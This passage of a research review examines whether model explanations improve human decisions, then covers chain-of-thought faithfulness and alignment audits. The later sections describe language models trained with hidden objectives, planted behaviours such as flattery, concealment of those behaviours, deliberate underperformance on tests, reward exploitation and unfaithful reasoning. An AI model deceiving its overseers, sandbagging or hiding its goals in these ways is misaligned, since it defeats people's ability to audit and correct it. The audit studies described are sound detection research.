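The force plot ranked high for perceived bias but apparently did poorly in Collaris and colleagues' quiz. The two studies tested different things, and a chart that is awkward for working out sums may still make it obvious that race or sex affected a prediction. A developer of one of these biased models who picked the chart that produced the most trust would have picked the one with which people perceived the least bias, so a rise in trust is a poor sign that an explanation works.

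## Do explanations improve decisions made with a model's advice?

A doctor who sees a model's risk score has to decide what to do about the patient and doesn't need to predict the score. An explanation is useful if it leads to better decisions. To test whether it does, researchers give people cases with known answers, such as loan applicants who did or did not repay, and count how many cases they judge correctly.

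### Why the prediction needs its own group

In the usual experiment, some people decide alone, some see the model's prediction, and some see the prediction with an explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation. The difference between the first and last groups also includes the effect of seeing the prediction.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. People shown a model's predictions and highlighted words were right 74.6% of the time. But the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have done better by always following its predictions. In all eight earlier results that Bansal and colleagues compared, the model did better alone than people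 did with its help.

When people using a model do better than either could alone, researchers call it complementary performance. A model that is much more accurate than people leaves little room for this, because people may also be wrong about most of the cases the model gets wrong.

### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

Overall accuracy can hide what an explanation does. Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so describing it takes two numbers:

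following rate = share of the model's correct predictions that people accept

overriding rate = share of the model's wrong predictions that people reject

If there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one gives the right one, so

accuracy = *p* × following rate + (1 − *p*) × overriding rate

where *p* is the model's accuracy. Suppose a model predicts whether 100 loan applicants will repay, and is right about 75 of them. The table shows how three loan officers might use its advice.

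| Loan officer | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees predictions only | 60 of 75 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 75 |
| Sees explanations too | 66 of 75 (88%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 75 |
| Accepts everything | 75 of 75 (100%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 75 |

All three make 75 correct decisions, but the officer with explanations catches six fewer of the model's mistakes than the officer without them. Because this model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a one-point rise in the following rate makes up for a three-point fall in the overriding rate. With an accurate model, anything that makes people agree with it more often tends to raise their accuracy, even if they get worse at spotting errors. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance, and the officer with explanations does this in 64% of the cases where the model is wrong.

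If a question has more than two possible answers, people can reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Some researchers therefore count an override as a success only if it leads to the right answer.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that blindly accepting the advice would not be the best strategy. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The model was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished the task.

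The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, such as 85%. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, they were written arguments of at most two sentences, based on a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's explanation of the predicted answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the prediction and confidence score on any of the three tasks. Explanations that used phrases picked by a person did no better than LIME's, so faults in LIME are unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of improvement.

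The averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw these obvious mistakes learned to rely on the model less.

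The researchers also tried giving reasons for both possible answers when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those predictions less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who doubts a prediction still has to work out the right answer. Participants still liked this version when a person had written the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

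### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. MIT Sloan, their business school, lists creating content among the tasks on which combinations are most likely to succeed.

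*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a successor that AI agents update by searching for new experiments, extracting the results and recalculating the average. Its estimated loss is 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so the new estimate is not good evidence that combinations have become worse.

These averages show how hard complementary performance is to achieve, but they don't isolate the effect of explanations. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues did so by comparing people who saw explanations with people who saw only predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond the prediction alone.

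People might learn to use explanations better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should design experiments in which people can learn, for instance from feedback, and measure whether they do. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, but explanations still gave no advantage across 50 reviews.

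### Letting people change the inputs

Another possible remedy is to let people change the model's inputs instead of showing them fixed highlights, as Krause, Perer and Bertini proposed. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants used US defendants' records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

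Some participants saw a linear model's prediction with the important features coloured. Others could also edit the defendant's age, number of earlier arrests and other details, or delete words from the biography, and see how the prediction changed.

Being able to change the inputs did not significantly improve accuracy on any task or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. People with either kind of help did better on the biographies than people without it, but no form of help made a significant difference on the defendant tasks. People who could change the inputs were still more likely to say that the model's help had been useful on both defendant tasks. They also took a median of about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for people with fixed explanations or none.

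In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who could change an applicant's details became better at predicting the model's output. The two results are compatible, because someone can learn exactly how a model treats age and still not know whether a particular 30-year-old will be arrested again.

Liu and colleagues suspect that changing the inputs reinforced people's existing biases. Participants who could change them were more likely to name age as a main influence on their own decisions in the release task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. Relying on these features may have been partly reasonable, since race was one of the three features most closely related to reoffending in the data.

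The researchers also looked for cases where people might correct the model. They trained it only on defendants about 25 or older, then tested it on younger ones. On the release task, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0%, slightly below the 55.9% that people achieved alone. Even then, people with its help were not significantly more accurate than the model. Every group that saw predictions also saw explanations, so the experiment compares two kinds of explanation but can't show whether either is better than none.

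### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. If checking takes as long as solving the problem, many will accept the model's answer unchecked. They tested this in five studies with 731 people.

Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, it also highlighted a path from the start to that exit. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

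On mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path did not noticeably reduce overreliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, it did, and people also chose the right exit more often. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, presumably because tracing them through the maze is tedious. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people never accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people tried this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

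These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance. But they depend on unusually helpful explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this, and may give a sensible list of reasons for a wrong prediction that someone will default on a loan.

### When an explanation lets people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. It compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The person can accept answers that pass the check and spend time only on the rest, which can help even if the model is less accurate than they are.

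Whether an explanation helps people make better decisions depends on the task as well as the kind of explanation. If a model is asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can tell from that sentence whether the model's answer is right. But if a model labels a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is scathing.

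Sometimes an explanation lets people confirm one answer but not the opposite one. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In 24 it did not, and in 21 of these, people using the model did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but they had also done so when given only the model's predictions and confidence scores. In all five results with checkable explanations, people using the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. One of the five came from the mazes, and the others came from trivia and other questions with definite answers.

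The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already public, so knowing that an explanation helped could have influenced whether they called it checkable. A stronger test would first measure how quickly and reliably people can check an explanation, then use that to predict how much it will improve their decisions.

Fok and Weld also conclude that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A highlighted path through a maze is useful even if the program found the exit another way, while a faithful list of a linear model's weights may be useless for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Evidence about the case may help the person deciding it more than an explanation of the model would.

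### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent sentences, which people may find easier to use than weights. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, supplied the predictions and wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

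The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. When the researchers analyzed correct and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the increase was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result matches what Bansal and colleagues found on beer reviews and the LSAT.

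Accuracy did rise in an experiment that Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose 16 listings for each person so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the details. Some people in each half received written explanations.

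| Advice shown | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% | +2.1 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% | +3.8 |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the share of correct decisions, which rose with explanations (one-sided p = 0.025). People followed correct advice more often with explanations than without (74.6% vs. 69.9%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (37.7% vs. 40.0%). That drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that people became better at spotting errors.

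The gain came from agreeing more with advice that was usually right. If the advice had been right about only a third of the cars, the same changes in the two rates would have cancelled out. Every group also did worse than the 75% accuracy they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

Seeing the separate verdicts made people override wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as a reason to trust the advice, and disagreement did not change their decisions.

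### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the help people got from a model's answer from the help they got from an explanation by revealing the two in stages. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, could change their answer after seeing the model's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written argument or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

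| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People answered more accurately after seeing the model's prediction, but their confidence didn't rise. Seeing the explanation then made them more confident without improving their accuracy. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones makes it possible to detect effects even with few participants. But everyone had already answered twice before seeing the explanation, so some may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

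In a second study, 100 people each solved ten such puzzles in a single step. Accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups that saw predictions. Adding explanations or probabilities made no significant difference. People who read a language model's argument corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while people who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%, but the differences in this rate were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

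The third study used LSAT questions and had the opposite result. Eighty people, 20 in each group, answered ten questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the predictions were right.

| What people saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
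| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. The groups were small, but the difference in accuracy was large and statistically significant.

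The experts' explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no significant benefit from them. These explanations were at most two sentences long. A fuller argument may be easier to check, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this. The verifiability account fits the LSAT result if people could follow the language model's argument and notice where it failed. It fits the puzzle result less well, because the explanations did not help there even though comparing a pattern's supposed rule with the pictures seems easy.

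Explanations have improved decisions on large mazes and, in one of two experiments, on logic questions, where a person can follow a path or an argument to the answer. They have not improved accuracy on reviews, visual puzzles, or predictions of income and exam results. On used-car prices, they raised accuracy but did not help people notice mistakes.

### Trained tutors and medical decisions

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public, and professionals might use explanations differently. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just writing "good job". GPT-4's suggested answers were right 80% of the time. Each participant worked without help, with suggestions alone, and with suggestions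 accompanied by written reasons, by highlighted words, and by both.

Neither written reasons nor highlights had a significant effect on accuracy. The tutors were right 70.3% of the time with GPT-4's suggestions alone and 72.6% with written reasons, while the public was right 74.2% and 74.8% of the time. Written reasons did increase overreliance, the rate at which people gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4, from 66.0% to 75.0% among the tutors and from 75.5% to 79.7% among the public. These rates include errors that people would have made anyway, since the tutors gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4 about 52% of the time without any help.

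The tutors also spent longer on each case when they had explanations to read, averaging 10.3 seconds with written reasons and 5.9 seconds with suggestions alone. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the public but also rejected more correct ones. Without help, the tutors were 69.6% accurate and the public 71.4%, so the tutors' training seems to have given them little advantage on this task. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when professionals have knowledge that a model lacks.

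There is less evidence from medicine. One of the eight earlier results that Bansal and colleagues compared concerned predicting the risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. People's predictions had an AUC of 0.66 alone and 0.78 with a model's predictions and explanations, but the model alone had an AUC of 0.81. The effect of the explanations can't be separated from that of the model's predictions using these figures. Fok and Weld's list includes a study of sepsis treatment in which showing people the importance of each feature did not help them and the model perform better together than either did alone.

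The verifiability account suggests why such gains may be hard to achieve. A doctor can't check a forecast against an outcome that hasn't happened yet, though an explanation can still expose a gross mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare, because a model can be wrong for reasons that look plausible. A model can also reach a correct diagnosis for bad reasons, so a doctor who rejected the diagnosis because of the mark might be making a mistake.

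## Does the approach work for image and language models?

Removing a drug from a patient's record can explain a prediction because a doctor knows what the drug is for. In 2017, Krause and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only with features that people can interpret, and said that images, audio and video often lack such features. A doctor can't interpret a scan from the brightness of a single pixel. Language models have a similar problem. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and one token among thousands rarely explains an answer. An explanation therefore has to use larger units that someone has chosen, such as image patches or whole sentences.

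With a table of patient records, a clinic can train both an additive model and a neural network and compare their accuracy. Nobody has written a rule list or an additive model that can summarise a contract or debug a program, so users of large language models have no readable alternative to compare. They can explain the network afterwards, use it unexplained or do without it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds a practical reason to explain these models from their inputs and outputs. Gradient-based methods are nearly impossible to apply because the models have billions of parameters and companies often keep them private.

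### Image classifiers

Attribution methods for images mark the regions that influenced a prediction. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the classifier varied widely between scenarios, so success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on another. Colin and colleagues suggest developing explanations that give people different kinds of information, instead of only improving attribution methods' scores on numerical tests.

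*HIVE* (2021) describes studies of four methods with nearly 1,000 participants. One method, Grad-CAM, draws a heat map for an existing network. The other three (BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree) are networks designed to be easier to interpret. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with stored examples called prototypes. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Only Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, so building the explanation into the network apparently did not solve the problem.

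*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) disputes how well HIVE measured the prototype methods. Participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which people do inconsistently. They also saw the prototypes sorted by class, without scores for how strongly each one matched the image, although many such networks don't work that way. The poor results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore be partly due to how the study displayed the prototypes. This objection doesn't apply to the heat maps.

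### Altering the prompt

A person can study a language model much as Prospector's users studied a diabetes model, by changing part of the input and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE. One language model reads another's responses to real users' prompts and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find what causes the behaviour. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the system collects 30 responses to each version.

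In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a random-number function with parameters named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead, the model wrote a comedy.

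This approach largely avoids meaningless features, because the agent makes edits that a person can describe. It costs about one or two dollars per behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues think many of their agent's written explanations are partly wrong or leave out important causes, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. Some edits change several things at once. Others change the output for no apparent reason, as when a small rewording changes a character's name from Sarah to Anna.

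### Asking the model to explain itself

Language models can also explain themselves. A user can ask for a reason after the answer, or ask the model to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought). Step-by-step reasoning is not a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and it can affect the answer. Explaining the model is then no longer guaranteed to leave its accuracy unchanged. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a language model for explanations can make its answers worse. An analyst who asks for reasons may also be studying slightly different behaviour from what other users see.

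A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two influential results from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write reasoning to justify an answer they actually took from a superficial cue in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, which cannot have depended entirely on the written steps in those cases.

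*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) concludes that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the data set, so a good result on one task doesn't justify trust on another. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, seem to be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three of them were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although that study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints and looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful in this test too, but not entirely faithful.

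Hint tests can also make a method look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues mention a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 points on more general questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that such tests rely on weaknesses that disappear as models improve. If a model ignores every hint, researchers cannot use these tests to detect unfaithful explanations.

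### Do a model's explanations predict its answers?

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) does this with altered questions, much as Hase and Bansal did with altered film reviews, and calls it counterfactual simulatability. People either predict the model's answer to an altered question or decide that the explanation doesn't settle it. The explanation is precise if their predictions match the model's answers, and general if it also shows how the model treats questions other than the original.

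The altered question has to stay close to the original. Suppose a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill would depend on what it has learned about dollar bills, which was not relevant to the original explanation.

Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieves:

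normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets, one of which was the Pima diabetes data. Most pairs described two real people who differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted the tested models' answers. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement achieved, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. The explanations therefore contained real information about the models but left most of the predictors' errors uncorrected.

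Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, although its stated principle implied that it would continue both times.

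*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares self-explanations with explanations obtained by altering the input. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A program altered parts of each passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the answer. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each small model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows the average change in the share of predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer.

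| Explanation of the first answer | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | +2.1 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +3.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +21.5 |

Single words did not help, and this contrast with sentences supports the worry about features. Rewriting the evidence in smoother prose did not make it more useful either.

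The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret because about three-quarters of it seems to come from information about the passage and the questions, rather than about the particular model. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when that office was founded, so GPT-5-mini could take the answer straight from the reasoning.

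Explanations help people much less than they help these language-model judges. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct answers out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On a larger set of these questions, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Tests that use language models as predictors can therefore greatly overstate how much explanations help people.

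Researchers disagree about whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations of the same answers did, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then trained each to predict the other from the same evidence the other had received about itself. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. The two results are compatible, because the habits that shape a model's answers may also shape its explanations, which would make the explanations informative even if the model could not observe its own workings.

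### Auditing with and without access to internals

If inputs and outputs are enough to understand a model, investigators who see only its behaviour should find faults as often as those who can also inspect its internals. Researchers test this by planting a fault and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. They gave four teams different levels of access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective. It also mentions another 2025 exercise, in which access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such exercises involve few teams and models, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

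AI agents can attempt the same audit many times, starting afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the auditing game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a program pooled the findings of many agents. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may not hold for other faults.

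Sheshadri and colleagues tested more models and got a different result. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained the resulting 56 models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

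The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with its best tool. With that tool, a second language model writes many varied texts, and the model being tested continues them as raw text, outside the usual conversation format. With another tool, which makes the model write the user's next message, the agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs. This tool was especially good at exposing models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, because the imaginary users these models wrote often claimed to work there. Neither tool requires access to the model's internals, but a customer with only a chat window couldn't use them.

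Five tools that read or altered the models' internals did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, changed it by less than one percentage point on a second group, and lowered it by nearly four points on the other two groups. The average effect across all 56 models was close to zero.

This is weaker evidence for behavioural methods than it seems. Without the second language model to write prompts, the text-continuation tool was no better than chat, so much of the benefit came from trying more prompts. The tool also worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, because they tended to reproduce those descriptions. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also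 observed that their agent often failed to use good evidence from a tool, which a more capable investigator might not do.

A model's fault is easier to find by questioning if the model describes it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age, and found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its bias and how often an agent discovered it from behaviour alone. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this directly. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten facts, for example about a car. They also trained some models to state their true rule and some to state a false one, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An investigator saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on other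 cases.

| Extra information | No explanation training | Trained to state the true rule | Trained to state a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients inside the network to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, helped by about four to six points in all three groups. The logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate states into words, made little difference, and neither did most other ways of reading the network's internals. Asking for reasons was the best method when the reasons were true, but it was worse than using no method when they were false.

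The investigators in this experiment could not choose which cases to submit, although being able to choose them is the main advantage of probing a model from outside. Someone who could change one fact at a time might have identified the relevant facts without any access to the network. Zhong and colleagues call this a natural next step.

### Audits of clinical models

For neural networks trained on tables of patient data, access to the weights seems to add little when an investigator can choose the inputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship or a bias in some of them. GPT-6 Astra then investigated the networks by writing and running code, with access to either their weights or only their predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and the biased group of patients in all 6, and did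 as well with predictions as with weights. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable on networks with only 3,457 weights.

For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang trained eight models on real stroke patients' records and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only the copies' predictions. A script written by people who knew which kinds of flaw to expect found all 24. The prompt had also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to report, so the result doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected one. Access to the weights of two unaltered neural networks hardly improved its descriptions of them.

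The audit also reported many problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small steps in the predicted risk, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. On the unaltered models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. A hospital would have to sort through such reports, though it could check them with further queries.

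GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Krause, Perer and Bertini had hoped that interpreting models would help people discover things about their data, but most of these relationships described the models rather than the patients.

### Faults that nobody planted

The clinical models had only 25 inputs, so an investigator could try a good range of cases. A language model accepts any text, and a behaviour that appears only with certain users may never come up in an audit. Examining the model's internals would be most valuable for finding such behaviours, if it revealed what to look for.

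Tests on planted faults may exaggerate how well these tools do this. Training a model to have a narrow fault often leaves unusual content in its internal activity, which a tool can pick out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested three such tools on behaviour that arose naturally, including Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. This was true for both models studied and for all three families of language model used as the agent.

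The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The agent could not alter the prompt or the network's internals, because that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

The tools are unnecessary for behaviour like this, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit. In the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic uses them for harder questions, such as whether a model knew that its code was concealing misbehaviour. Designing an edit that would settle such a question is often difficult. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools may still provide evidence about internal states that no other method can, but that people should treat causal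 claims based on them as only suggestive.

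## How should interpretation be defined and measured, and which studies are needed?

In 2016, Krause and colleagues asked for user studies to define interpretation and compare solutions. They named four subjective properties that play a role in interpretation (plausibility, comprehension, trustworthiness and actionability) but did not propose a way to measure any of them. These properties can conflict. For example, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia is easy to comprehend, but doctors find it implausible, and acting on it would endanger patients.

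### What people mean by interpretability

Lipton noticed that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several different ideas, rather than having a definition that everyone agreed on but nobody had written down.

People want interpretable models for at least five purposes: to trust a model, to look for causes, to judge whether the model will work in new conditions, to get information for a decision, and to check that the model is fair. Trust itself has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is usually right, an accuracy figure is enough. But trust may also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. Handing decisions over to a model makes them no worse if it makes mistakes only where people would too, but a human supervisor is still useful if it fails on cases that people find easy.

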